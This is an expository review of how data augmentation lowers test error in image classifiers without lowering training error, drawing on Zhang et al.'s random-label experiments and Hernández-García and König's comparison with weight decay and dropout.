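# Data augmentation as a regulariser: lower test error without lower training error

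## What the claim says and how it is measured

Data augmentation trains a machine learning model on altered copies of its training examples to make it more accurate on examples outside that data. It is most common in image recognition, where typical alterations are shifts, crops, mirror reflections, small rotations and changes of brightness or contrast. The altered copy usually keeps the original's label, since a picture of a cat moved a few pixels is still a picture of a cat. *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization* (Hernández-García and König, 2018) notes that the technique has also worked in recognising speech, separating instruments in music and classifying text.

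Augmentation often lowers test error even when the model already fits its training data perfectly. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a small version of Inception, an image-classifying neural network, on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. The network labelled 100% of the training images correctly both with and without random cropping, but cropping raised its accuracy on the test images from 85.75% to 89.31%, which means a quarter fewer mistakes. This improvement therefore cannot come from higher training accuracy.

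A model's training error is its error on the examples it learned from. Its test error is its error on held-out examples. Because the model did not train on these, the test error estimates how well it will do on new examples of the same kind. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, uses the term this way and reserves "generalization error" for the true error on new examples. Zhang and colleagues instead call the gap the "generalization error". When the training error is zero, the gap equals the test error.

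Test error is by definition training error plus the gap between the two, so the whole improvement on CIFAR-10, from 14.25% to 10.69% test error, comes from a narrower gap. Dive into Deep Learning makes the general point that once training error is zero, test error can fall only if the gap narrows. This arithmetic does not explain why the gap narrows.

A model interpolates its training data when it fits every example exactly. Large neural networks can usually do this because they have many more weights, or adjustable numbers, than fitting the data requires. A model's effective capacity is the range of labelings that the model and its training procedure can fit in practice. A model with a large effective capacity can interpolate the same data in many ways that lead to different predictions on new inputs. Some of these ways involve memorisation, in which the model fits individual examples in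 a way that does not generalise to others.

### The ordinary and the augmented training loss

Training adjusts the weights so as to make a loss small. The loss is a number that grows as the model's output departs from the label. For n training examples with inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ, a model f with weights w, and a loss function ℓ, the ordinary average training loss is

L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ( f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ )

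With augmentation, training minimises a different quantity. If t stands for a random alteration and Eₜ for the average over all the alterations that might come up, the augmented loss is

A(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ Eₜ[ ℓ( f(t(xᵢ); w), yᵢ ) ]

*Data Augmentation Revisited* (He, Xie and colleagues, 2019) compared these two quantities directly, and recent theory still starts from them. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (Morisset, Durmus and Hardy, 2026) uses a squared-error version in which the alteration may also change the label and training minimises a weighted mixture of L and A.

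An exact average over alterations often can't be computed, because there may be infinitely many of them. The usual substitute, described in *The geometry of invariant learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026), is to draw a finite number of alterations and average over those. They can be drawn once or continually. *Affinity and Diversity* (Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues, 2020) calls augmentation "static" if it alters the whole training set once, which leaves the number of distinct images unchanged, and "dynamic" if it makes a new random alteration each time an image is used. Dynamic augmentation is standard practice. With it, a network that passes over the data a hundred times may be trained on a hundred versions of each image.

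A model is invariant to an alteration if it gives the same output for an example and its altered copy. Unlike the ordinary loss L(w), the augmented loss A(w) favours invariance. Suppose each picture is mirrored half of the time. Then A(w) is zero only if the model is right about both the original pictures and their reflections, whereas L(w) can be zero even if the model is wrong about every reflection. Favouring invariance is useful only if the alteration leaves the correct label unchanged. Bouyahia and colleagues mention handwritten digits, where a rotation can turn something close to a 6 into something close to a 9. A model trained on such copies with their old labels learns some wrong answers.

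Researchers most often compare augmentation with weight decay and dropout. Weight decay adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights to the training loss L(w), so training minimises L(w) + (α/2)‖w‖², where the constant α sets the strength of the penalty. In effect, each training step shrinks all the weights by a small fraction before making the usual correction. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of the network during training. Both can be used without knowing what the examples depict, whereas augmentation requires knowing or guessing which alterations leave the label correct.

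### What a regulariser is supposed to do

Most researchers count all three techniques as regularisers. In the chapter *Regularization for Deep Learning* of their textbook *Deep Learning*, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) define regularisation as any change to the way a model learns that is intended to lower its generalisation error (its error on new inputs) "but not its training error".

Earlier drafts of the chapter word this differently. *Regularization*, the draft of March 2015, describes extra constraints on the model that are "not designed to help fit the training set". *Regularization of Deep or Distributed Models*, the draft of August 2015, uses the term for whatever a designer includes to make up for the limitations of the training data, and its opening paragraph describes strategies that lower test error "possibly at the expense of increased training error". The finished chapter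 keeps the sentence about increased training error in its first paragraph, on the same page as the definition. The natural reading of the two together is that a regulariser does not aim to lower training error and may well raise it.

Training error may also go down. Kukačka, Golkov and Cremers (2017) find the textbook definition "slightly restrictive" because weight decay lowered the training error of AlexNet, an influential image classifier of 2012. They prefer to define regularisation as any supplementary technique intended to improve results on the test set. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues call the word "ill-defined" and report that it is commonly used for anything that reduces generalisation error "without necessarily reducing training error". Hernández-García and König separately disagree with Zhang and colleagues over whether augmentation is an explicit or an implicit regulariser. On all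 of these accounts, though, a technique counts as a regulariser because it is meant to lower test error, and its effect on training error has to be measured.

### Two readings of the claim

The claim that augmentation lowers test error without lowering training error can mean that the gain does not come from fitting the training examples better. It can also mean, more strongly, that training error does not change.

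The weaker reading is that augmentation lowers test error for some reason other than a better fit to the training data. A rise in training error is consistent with this, since a worse fit can hardly be what improved the model. The weaker reading would be false for a model that fitted its training data badly until augmentation improved the fit, if test error fell for that reason. The stronger reading is that training error stays the same, so any clear rise or fall refutes it.

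In the best-known cases, the model trained without augmentation already has zero training error. Augmentation cannot lower that error further, so the lack of a decrease is not evidence of anything special about augmentation. The decrease in test error is the informative result.

### Which training error

A test of either reading can give opposite answers depending on whether we measure the model on the original examples or the altered copies, and whether we count mistakes or average the loss.

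A network's training loss can keep falling long after its training error reaches zero. A classifier gets an image right as long as the correct class has the highest score. Cross-entropy, the loss that classifiers are usually trained to minimise, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, so it stays above zero until that probability reaches one. With two classes, a model that gives the correct class a probability of 60% on every training image has a training error of zero and a loss of 0.51. A model that gives it 99% has the same training error but a loss of 0.01.

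Whether the loss is measured on original images or augmented copies matters at least as much. He et al. measured both losses for PreActResNet-18, a medium-sized image network, on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100. They compared ordinary crops and flips alone with crops and flips plus a stronger method, either AutoAugment or Mixup. AutoAugment applies image alterations selected by an automated search, while Mixup blends two images and their labels in the same proportion.

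| Augmentation | Loss on altered copies | Loss on original images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 0.0033 | 0.0011 | 75.79% |
| With AutoAugment | 0.245 | 0.0009 | 79.33% |
| With Mixup | 1.356 | 0.098 | 78.95% |

The AutoAugment network's loss on its altered copies, which is the loss that training minimised, is 74 times the baseline's. On the original images, its loss is 0.0002 lower than the baseline's, and both networks give the correct class a typical probability of about 99.9%. The higher loss on the altered copies therefore does not mean that AutoAugment fits the original images worse. The 0.0002 difference is also unlikely to have caused the gain of three and a half points in test accuracy.

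Mixup raised the loss on the original images about ninetyfold, but test accuracy still improved. The rise refutes the stronger reading for this measure but is consistent with the weaker one. The loss on the blended images was much larger, partly because cross-entropy against a label that is 70% cat and 30% dog cannot reach zero. He et al. regard a slightly higher loss on the original data as the general rule and AutoAugment as an interesting exception. Their baseline already includes crops and flips, so the table compares more augmentation with less and has no results for training without augmentation.

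Studies differ in which of these numbers they report. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues use the final training loss on augmented data to measure an augmentation's "Diversity", meaning how complex the altered data are for the model, so a high value does not indicate that training went wrong. In their tests with random labels, Zhang and colleagues report a "training accuracy" for augmented networks that is a running average over freshly altered images. This differs from accuracy on the original set because the images are altered and the weights are still changing while the average accumulates.

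The generalisation gap is ambiguous in the same way. Bouyahia and colleagues first define it as usual, as the expected loss on new data minus the loss on the original training examples, and then give a version for augmentation that subtracts the loss on the altered copies instead. Under strong augmentation, as He and colleagues observe, the training loss on the copies can exceed the test loss. The second gap is then negative, while the first may still be positive for the same network.

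### A worked example

A small example with the same structure can be worked out by hand. The true rule is y = x₁ + x₂, and the only training example is the input (2, 0) with the label 2. The model is linear, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the loss is squared error. A perfect fit requires 2w₁ = 2, so w₁ = 1, but w₂ can take any value, so there are infinitely many perfect fits.

Suppose training ends at the solution with the smallest weights, (1, 0). Gradient descent, the standard method of training by small corrections, does this in a linear model if it starts from zero, as Zhang and colleagues explain. Every correction is a multiple of a training input, so the final weights must be a multiple of (2, 0), and the only such multiple that fits is (1, 0).

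If we add the copy with its coordinates swapped, (0, 2), and keep the label 2, the model must also satisfy 2w₂ = 2, so the only perfect fit is (1, 1). Swapping the coordinates at random half of the time gives the same fit, because the augmented loss is ½(2w₁ − 2)² + ½(2w₂ − 2)², which is zero only at (1, 1).

The error on the original training example is zero with or without the added copy. The test inputs are (0, 2) and (1, 1), and the true value for both is 2. The weights learned without the copy, (1, 0), predict 0 and 1, so the squared errors are 4 and 1 and their mean is 2.5. The weights learned with the copy, (1, 1), predict 2 for both inputs, so the mean squared error is 0. The improvement on (0, 2) is unsurprising because that input is identical to the added copy, but the error on (1, 1) also falls to zero, and that input was in neither training set.

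The augmented model does fit better in one sense. On the pair of examples (2, 0) and (0, 2), the unaugmented model has a mean squared error of 2 and the augmented model has an error of 0. Augmentation improved the fit to the altered copies and left the fit to the original data unchanged.

Augmentation made the weights larger here, (1, 1) instead of (1, 0), so it did not work by keeping them small. Weight decay on the single original example gives w₁ = 8/(8 + α) and w₂ = 0. With α = 8 the weights are (½, 0), the training error rises from 0 to 1, and the test error rises from 2.5 to 3.125. The second weight stays at zero for every α because the information that the second coordinate matters came from the swap, and is in neither the penalty nor the original example.

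The swap helps because exchanging the two coordinates doesn't change the label under the true rule. If the rule were y = x₁ instead, the original example would still be (2, 0) with the label 2, so training would produce the same two models, both with zero error on that example. But the true values at (0, 2) and (1, 1) would be 0 and 1. The unaugmented model would predict both correctly, and augmentation would raise the mean squared test error from 0 to 2.5.

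## Zhang et al. (2016): networks trained with augmentation switched on and off

Zhang and colleagues made the same comparison as the worked example, but with image classifiers that have more than a million weights instead of two. They trained each network several times on the same images, switching augmentation, weight decay and dropout on or off, and recorded its training and test accuracy. In a second experiment, which also informed their conclusion about regularisers, they replaced the training labels with random ones.

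### The networks and the settings

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 pixels square. Zhang and colleagues normally cut a 28-pixel square from the centre of each image and used it as the network's input. The only augmentation in the CIFAR-10 comparison was random cropping, which presumably took the square from a random position instead, giving 25 possible versions of each image.

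Zhang and colleagues trained small versions of Inception and AlexNet, which are convolutional networks that apply the same small filters all over the image. They also trained two multilayer perceptrons, simpler networks that treat an image as a plain list of numbers. All four had 24 to 35 weights per training image. They tried cropping only on the convolutional networks.

ImageNet is much larger, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes and 50,000 more for testing. The network was Inception V3, a full-sized model, and the augmentation came from the standard code of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library. The usual alterations for photographs are random crops and random changes of brightness, saturation, hue and contrast. Only the ImageNet runs used dropout. Augmentation, weight decay and dropout could each be on or off, which allows eight combinations. Zhang and colleagues report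 four of them: all three on, all three off, augmentation alone and weight decay alone.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The last column of this table is training accuracy minus test accuracy, which equals the generalisation gap.

| Network | Random cropping | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | no | no | 100.0% | 85.75% | 14.25 |
| Inception | yes | no | 100.0% | 89.31% | 10.69 |
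| Inception | no | yes | 100.0% | 86.03% | 13.97 |
| Inception | yes | yes | 100.0% | 89.05% | 10.95 |
| AlexNet | no | no | 100.0% | 76.07% | 23.93 |
| AlexNet | yes | no | 99.82% | 79.66% | 20.16 |
| AlexNet | no | yes | 100.0% | 77.36% | 22.64 |
| AlexNet | yes | yes | 99.90% | 81.22% | 18.68 |

Without weight decay, cropping let Inception classify 356 more of the 10,000 test images correctly. Weight decay alone raised the number of correct classifications by only 28, and adding it to cropping lowered the number by 26.

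AlexNet gained about as much from cropping, 3.59 points, but its training accuracy fell from 100% to 99.82%, which is 90 more mistakes among the 50,000 training images. The gap between training and test accuracy therefore narrowed by 3.77 points, slightly more than test error fell. Weight decay alone raised AlexNet's test accuracy by 1.29 points, about a third as much as cropping.

Inception satisfies both readings of the claim, since its test error fell and the number of mistakes it made on the training set did not change. AlexNet satisfies the weaker reading but narrowly fails the stronger one.

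All eight networks in the table fit the training images almost perfectly, yet their test accuracy ranges from 76% to 89%. The perceptrons' test accuracy was much lower. With no regulariser, the one with three hidden layers also reached 100% on the training images, but only 52.39% on the test images. Evidently, we can infer little about a network's test error from the fact that it interpolates its training data.

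### Results on ImageNet

Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet is the share of images for which the network's highest-scoring class is correct. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct class is among the five highest-scoring. The gap below is a difference in top-1 accuracy.

| Regularisers | Top-1 training | Top-5 training | Top-1 test | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.53% | 100.0% | 59.80% | 39.73 |
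| Augmentation | 92.33% | 99.17% | 72.95% | 19.38 |
| Weight decay | 90.60% | 100.0% | 67.18% | 23.42 |
| Augmentation, weight decay and dropout | 92.18% | 99.21% | 77.84% | 14.34 |

Augmentation alone cut test error by about a third, from 40.20% to 27.05%, and raised training error from 0.47% to 7.67%. The gap between them shrank by 20.35 points, of which 13.15 came from lower test error and 7.20 from higher training error. So the stronger reading is false on ImageNet, at least for training error as Zhang and colleagues measured it.

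Adding weight decay and dropout to augmentation raised test accuracy by another 4.89 points but changed training accuracy by only 0.15 points.

Part of augmentation's advantage comes from how long the networks trained. The network without regularisers reached a test accuracy of 63.16% partway through training and then got worse. Stopping it at that point would have cut the advantage from 13.15 points to 9.79. Zhang and colleagues caution that the benefit of stopping early is only potential, because they chose the stopping point using the test images. A proper trial would choose it on one set of images and measure accuracy on another.

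### Which images, how many runs and a possible misprint

Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they measured the training accuracies in these two tables on original images or altered copies. They specify altered copies only for the augmented runs with random labels, where they note that "training accuracy" means something slightly different. That note might imply that the main tables use the original images, but it might equally apply to every augmented run.

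TensorFlow's tutorial *Convolutional Neural Networks*, which is built around CIFAR-10, has one function that prepares images for evaluation and another that prepares distorted images for training. A researcher who reused such code could measure training accuracy either by running the finished network on undistorted training images or by using the accuracy it reached on distorted ones during training.

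The weaker reading holds whichever they did. On CIFAR-10 the unaugmented networks made no training mistakes for augmentation to correct. On ImageNet the unaugmented network got 99.53% of its training images right, so augmentation could have corrected at most the remaining 0.47%. That seems unlikely to explain a gain of 13 points on the test images.

The stronger reading depends on whether the 92.33% on ImageNet was measured on altered copies or on the original images. If it was measured on altered copies, the network may have made far fewer mistakes on the originals, and training error on them could have risen by much less than 7.20 points. He and colleagues' AutoAugment network likewise had a high loss only on altered copies. The uncertainty about what was measured makes the ImageNet result weaker evidence about training error on the original images than it appears, and it also applies to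 AlexNet's 90 extra mistakes.

Both tables also omit the training loss, so cropping may have changed Inception's loss on the original images in either direction.

Neither table includes repeated runs or error bars, so the variation between runs with different random starting weights is unknown. We can estimate the error from testing on a limited number of images. For 10,000 test images and an accuracy near 86%, the standard error is about 0.35 percentage points. The difference between two such accuracies has a standard error of about half a point if we treat them as independent. Cropping's gain of 3.56 points on Inception is about seven times that, while weight decay's 0.28 is less than one standard error. Cropping also helped in all four available comparisons, on two networks with and without weight decay, by between 3.02 and 3.86 points, which partly makes up for the missing repeats. On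 ImageNet, a gain of 13 points is far too large to be sampling error.

The ImageNet row for weight decay lists a top-1 training accuracy of 90.60% and a top-5 training accuracy of 100.0%. If both figures are correct, the network's first choice was wrong for about 120,000 training images, yet the correct class was among its top five for practically all of them. No other row in the table shows a similar pattern. The augmented networks have top-1 training accuracies of about 92% and top-5 accuracies of about 99.2%. Three networks trained on random labels have top-1 accuracies between 87.81% and 95.20%, and top-5 accuracies of at most 99.14%. The 90.60% may be a misprint for 99.60%, which would fit well with a top-5 accuracy of 100.0%, but this is a guess.

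The later version of the paper, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021), published in *Communications of the ACM*, does not settle whether the 90.60% is correct. It reprints the CIFAR-10 table unchanged but refers readers to the original appendix for the ImageNet table. If the figure is wrong, weight decay's gap on ImageNet is about 32 points instead of 23. The comparison between augmentation and no regulariser does not use that row.

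### Random labels and Rademacher complexity

For the random-label test, Zhang and colleagues gave every training image a label drawn at random from the available classes, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane". They kept these labels fixed throughout training and did not change the network, the learning rate or the other settings. The images and labels had no relationship that would carry over to new images, so a network could reach low training error only by memorising the training labels.

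With no regulariser, Inception matched the labels of 100% of the randomly labelled CIFAR-10 training images and 9.78% of the test images, where guessing gives 10%. AlexNet got 99.82% and 9.86%. On ImageNet, Inception V3 fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels, with no change to the settings. Convolutional networks could also fit labels attached to images of random noise. Training on random labels took longer, but only by a small factor, which Jason Hartford puts at about three for CIFAR-10 in his slides on the paper.

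Zhang and colleagues also ran experiments in which they randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. At intermediate levels, the networks must have learned the remaining patterns in the correct labels while memorising the wrong ones.

These results are a problem for a standard explanation of generalisation, which starts from a limit on what a class of models can fit. If the class can fit only a few of the possible labelings, a model that fits the training data is unlikely to have done so by luck and should do nearly as well on new data. One measure of this limit is Rademacher complexity, the degree to which the class can match labels assigned by coin flips.

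To compute it, ignore the labels of the n training inputs and toss a fair coin for each, writing σᵢ = +1 for heads and σᵢ = −1 for tails. Then find the model h in the class H whose outputs agree best with the tosses. The empirical Rademacher complexity is the average of that best agreement over all possible tosses:

R̂ₙ(H) = E_σ [ sup_{h ∈ H} (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

Here E_σ is the average over the tosses and sup is the largest value that any model in H can attain or approach. Suppose every model answers +1 or −1. A class with a single model has complexity 0, because its fixed answers match the coins half the time on average, so the matches and mismatches cancel. Now take two inputs and a class with two models, one that always answers +1 and one that always answers −1. The best agreement is 1 if the two coins land alike and 0 if they differ, so the complexity is ½. A class that can produce every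 pattern of answers has complexity 1.

A standard theorem turns this number into a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training examples, every model in H satisfies

expected error on new data ≤ training error + R̂ₙ(H) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

If R̂ₙ(H) is 0.05 and n is large, a model with no training errors will be wrong on little more than 5% of new examples. If R̂ₙ(H) is 1, the right-hand side is at least 1, so the theorem guarantees only that the error rate is no more than 100%, which is true of any model. Researchers call such a bound vacuous.

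Training on random labels approximately measures R̂ₙ(H). When n is 50,000, one random labelling gives a good estimate, because changing a single ±1 label changes the best agreement by at most 2/n, so the result varies little between labellings. CIFAR-10 has ten classes instead of two, but a network that can memorise random labels from ten classes should find two no harder. Perfect training accuracy therefore means that R̂ₙ(H) is about 1.

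The same conclusion follows more simply from Rademacher complexity, which depends on the inputs and the class of models but not on the true labels. A bound based on it therefore allows the same gap for correct labels as for random ones. Inception's gap with random labels is 90 points, so any valid bound of this kind must allow at least that much and cannot explain why the gap with correct labels is only 14.25 points. Nor can it explain why cropping reduces that gap to 10.69 points, since the Inception architecture can represent the same functions with or without cropping.

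Zhang and colleagues observed almost no training error on random labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this result counts against the reply that the architecture can represent many functions that training would never find, and that only the effective capacity matters. If the effective capacity were small, the training error would have been high.

Zhang and colleagues extend the argument to two other measures. The VC dimension of a class of models is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way, and for these networks it exceeds the size of the training set. They also prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labeling of n examples with d input numbers each. For the cropped CIFAR-10 images that comes to 102,352 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception. Uniform stability is the most that replacing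 one training example could change the trained model's loss, over all possible data. It depends on the training algorithm and not on the particular labels, so it too has the same value for true and random labels.

The random-label test rules out explanations that look only at how much a network could fit, but bounds that take account of the data and the solution training finds can still work. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) tests one such bound on a small network trained to tell cats from dogs in 4,000 CIFAR-10 images. The bound's main term and the true generalisation gap both rise with the share of random labels, because noisier labels force larger corrections during training. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points to PAC-Bayes bounds, which allow a huge class of models but give some solutions more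 weight than others in advance. These bounds have given non-vacuous guarantees for models with billions of weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly concludes that bounds based on the architecture alone are usually too weak.

The paper won a best paper award at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2017, and the conference's summary review called it groundbreaking. But the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich found the results "completely unsurprising". Researchers already knew that large networks can represent almost any function. The experiment showed that ordinary training, with ordinary settings, finds weights that fit random labels.

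### "Neither necessary nor by itself sufficient"

Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation may improve generalisation but is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling the gap between training and test error. The 2021 version repeats this sentence word for word. They count augmentation as explicit regularisation, a classification that Hernández-García and König dispute.

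"Not necessary" means that networks generalise well without any of the three techniques. With all of them off, Inception classified 85.75% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. On ImageNet it classified 59.80% correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Its top-5 accuracy on ImageNet was 80.38%, close to the 83.6% that AlexNet achieved with regularisation when it won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Zhang and colleagues infer that a better architecture can bring larger gains than regularisers do. The CIFAR-10 results fit this inference, since replacing AlexNet with Inception without regularisers raised test accuracy by 9.68 percentage points, nearly three times the gain from cropping in either network.

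Much simpler models gave a similar result. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, exactly with a kernel method, which makes predictions from the similarity between images. Without augmentation or a weight penalty, test error was 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with a wavelet filter halved it to 0.6%, and adding a weight penalty improved neither figure. The norm of the solution's weights, a measure of their size, rose from about 220 to 390 with the filter. As in the worked example, the better of two exact fits had the larger weights, so small weights cannot fully explain why some exact fits generalise.

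The evidence that regularisation is not sufficient by itself to control the gap between training and test accuracy comes from random labels. Inception V3 with both weight decay and dropout fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels but got 0.09% of the test images right. On CIFAR-10, the small Inception fitted random labels perfectly with weight decay and almost perfectly with random cropping. The exception was AlexNet with weight decay, which failed to converge on random labels. No technique can produce a useful classifier from random labels, but a regulariser strong enough to control the gap by itself would have prevented the networks from memorising them, keeping training accuracy near chance and close to test accuracy.

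The claim that regularisers are not necessary for good generalisation can be reconciled with the paper's other remark that augmentation appears "significantly more powerful than just tuning weight decay or preventing low training error". A network can generalise without a regulariser and still improve with one. On ImageNet, a network with no regulariser covered most of the distance between guessing and the best result, and augmentation then removed a third of the remaining mistakes. An engineer who needs the lowest possible test error may still find augmentation indispensable, so the claim is true only for a modest standard of good generalisation.

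The part of the remark about "preventing low training error" is presumably based on the ImageNet row for weight decay. In that row, training accuracy is even lower than with augmentation (90.60% against 92.33%), and test accuracy is 5.77 points lower. If the 90.60% is a misprint, the comparison fails. A sounder comparison is between augmentation alone and all three regularisers together, which have nearly equal training accuracies but test accuracies of 72.95% and 77.84% respectively.

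The comparison with weight decay also depends on when training stops. The network with weight decay alone reached 72.57% accuracy on the ImageNet test images before declining to 67.18%. Its best result is within 0.4 points of the augmented network's final 72.95%. Zhang and colleagues don't report the augmented network's best result during training, which may have been higher. Augmentation clearly improved the finished networks' test accuracy more than weight decay did, but with early stopping the difference on ImageNet could be small.

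## Augmentation compared with weight decay and dropout

Zhang and colleagues treated augmentation as one regulariser among several, none of them essential. Hernández-García and König instead concluded from these experiments that augmentation is a different kind of technique from weight decay and dropout, and that a network trained with enough of it does not need the other two. Their results support the view that augmentation is usually the most useful of the three, but later work casts doubt on the claim that it makes weight decay unnecessary.

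### Explicit and implicit regularisers

Zhang and colleagues call data augmentation, weight decay and dropout explicit regularisers but do not define the term. They contrast these techniques with implicit regularisation, which comes from sources such as stochastic gradient descent, a form of gradient descent that updates the weights after each small batch of examples.

Hernández-García and König define explicit regularisers as techniques that are easy to add or remove and are "specifically and solely designed to constrain the effective capacity" of a model. Regularisation is implicit when the architecture, the data or the learning algorithm reduces overfitting without being designed to do so. Augmentation is also easy to remove, but it uses knowledge about images to supply plausible new examples. They class it as implicit because they argue that it does not change effective capacity.

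Hernández-García and König support this with the kind of bound described in the previous section, which is tighter when the class of models is smaller or there are more training examples. Weight decay and dropout aim to shrink the class of models, while augmentation resembles adding examples. They admit that altered copies are not independent examples, so one cannot simply count them as extra data in the formula.

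Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the phrase "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" covers augmentation as well as weight decay and dropout. Under the other definition, it covers only weight decay and dropout, and augmentation helps explain why networks generalise without them. Hernández-García and König conclude that we don't need to rethink generalisation if we rethink regularisation instead. That seems too strong, because the old capacity bounds already fail for the small Inception trained without any of the three techniques.

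The definition also affects what counts as a fair test of a new architecture. Hernández-García and König complain that some researchers leave out augmentation because they see it as a kind of cheating, yet keep weight decay and dropout as normal parts of the method. The two would instead keep augmentation and leave out weight decay and dropout.

A weakness of their definition is that it depends on what a technique is designed to do, which may differ from what it does. For example, the small Inception fitted random labels perfectly with weight decay on, so the penalty hardly constrained its capacity. One reason, given in *No Data Augmentation?* (Brigato and Mougiakakou, 2023), is that many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard range. Multiplying that layer's weights by ten then leaves the output unchanged, so a penalty on their size cannot rule out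 any function the layer could compute. The penalty instead changes the effective learning rate, because a correction of a given size alters small weights proportionally more than large ones. Hernández-García and König themselves note that dropout can be seen as a crude form of augmentation. The dispute is therefore mostly about terminology, except for the claim that augmentation does not reduce effective capacity, which experiments with random labels can test.

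### Results on the full datasets

Hernández-García and König trained three convolutional networks. All-CNN has 1.3 million weights in its CIFAR version, and the wide residual network WRN-28-10 has 36.5 million. DenseNet, in which each layer receives the outputs of the earlier layers in its block, has 0.8 million. They trained All-CNN and WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and DenseNet on the two CIFAR datasets.

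Hernández-García and König trained each network with no augmentation, light augmentation and heavier augmentation. The light version consisted of mirror flips and shifts of up to 10% of the image size. The heavier version, which they deliberately did not tune, added rotations of up to 22.5 degrees, scaling, shearing and changes of contrast and brightness. They trained every version with weight decay and dropout, at the strengths given in the networks' original papers, and again without either.

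The table gives test accuracy (top-1 for ImageNet) for the two networks with detailed results.

| Network and dataset | None of the three | Weight decay + dropout | Light augmentation | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-CNN, CIFAR-10 | 84.53% | 90.04% | 93.26% | 93.26% |
| All-CNN, CIFAR-100 | 57.99% | 66.50% | 69.26% | 70.85% |
| All-CNN, ImageNet | 56.53% | 58.09% | 63.79% | 63.35% |
| WRN, CIFAR-10 | 89.56% | 91.44% | 94.71% | 95.01% |
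| WRN, CIFAR-100 | 68.16% | 71.67% | 77.08% | 77.58% |
| WRN, ImageNet | 61.29% | 54.67% | 69.80% | 68.84% |

Light augmentation alone gave higher accuracy than weight decay plus dropout in every row, by at least 2.76 points. Adding weight decay and dropout to light augmentation changed accuracy little, raising it in three rows, lowering it in two and leaving it the same in one. Without the other regularisers, heavier augmentation did better than light in the four CIFAR rows and worse in the two ImageNet rows.

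Hernández-García and König report average relative gains over the bare model, dividing the rise in accuracy by the accuracy reached and using top-5 accuracy for ImageNet. The average gain was 3.02% with weight decay and dropout, 8.46% with light augmentation alone, and 7.88% with all three. Heavier augmentation gave an average gain of 8.68% alone and 7.92% with weight decay and dropout.

According to a footnote, the 3.02% average excludes the ImageNet result for the wide residual network, where weight decay and dropout without augmentation did 6.22% worse than the bare model. Including it would lower the average to about 1.9%, so the omission favours weight decay and dropout.

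There also seems to be an error in the other direction. According to the accuracies in the table, weight decay and dropout gave All-CNN a relative gain of 12.8% on CIFAR-100, or 18.2% when combined with light augmentation. The reported averages can't include these figures, because the standard deviations across networks and datasets are only 1.65 and 2.60 points. Hernández-García and König probably used All-CNN's accuracies without batch normalisation, 60.54% and 65.57%, as they did by mistake when they calculated the effects of network depth. With the right figures, the 3.02% average becomes a little over 4% before the omitted result is included, and the 7.88% average becomes about 8.7%, slightly above light augmentation alone. After this correction, augmentation still has the larger benefit, but weight decay and dropout no longer appear to make light augmentation slightly less effective.

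The All-CNN tested also differed from the original in having batch normalisation. Hernández-García and König also tested a version without it, which the original regularisation settings should suit better. With light augmentation, removing weight decay and dropout from this version lowered accuracy by 1.87 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.57 on CIFAR-100. With heavier augmentation, removing them lowered accuracy by 0.96 points on CIFAR-10 but raised it by 2.84 on CIFAR-100.

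### Fewer images and different depths

Hernández-García and König then reduced the amount of training data without adjusting the regularisers. With half the images, networks with light augmentation alone kept 91.47% of their own full-data accuracy on average, compared with 88.27% for networks that also had weight decay and dropout. With a tenth of the images, the figures were 67.55% and 60.89%.

Without augmentation, weight decay and dropout again made networks keep a smaller share of their accuracy at half the data (83.20% against 88.11%) and almost the same share at a tenth. Hernández-García and König infer that the two regularisers can be harmful here. But a network can keep a smaller share of a higher accuracy and still be better, as the results with a tenth of the images show:

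| Network and dataset | None of the three | Weight decay + dropout | Light augmentation | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-CNN, CIFAR-10 | 60.97% | 67.19% | 78.29% | 76.03% |
| WRN, CIFAR-10 | 60.39% | 70.73% | 79.19% | 76.00% |
| All-CNN, CIFAR-100 | 26.05% | 33.77% | 37.84% | 38.51% |
| WRN, CIFAR-100 | 23.65% | 34.11% | 39.24% | 36.65% |

Weight decay and dropout raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points in networks trained without augmentation. With light augmentation, they lowered it by two or three points in three of four cases. With light augmentation and half the training data, they raised it in three of four cases, but by less than a point.

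Changing the depth of All-CNN had a larger effect. With light augmentation, the original 12-layer network reached 93.26% accuracy on CIFAR-10 both with and without weight decay and dropout. With augmentation alone, a 9-layer version reached 90.02% and a 15-layer version 93.46%. With weight decay and dropout as well, they reached only 82.02% and 85.04%. On CIFAR-100, the 15-layer network reached 72.16% without weight decay and dropout and 52.03% with them.

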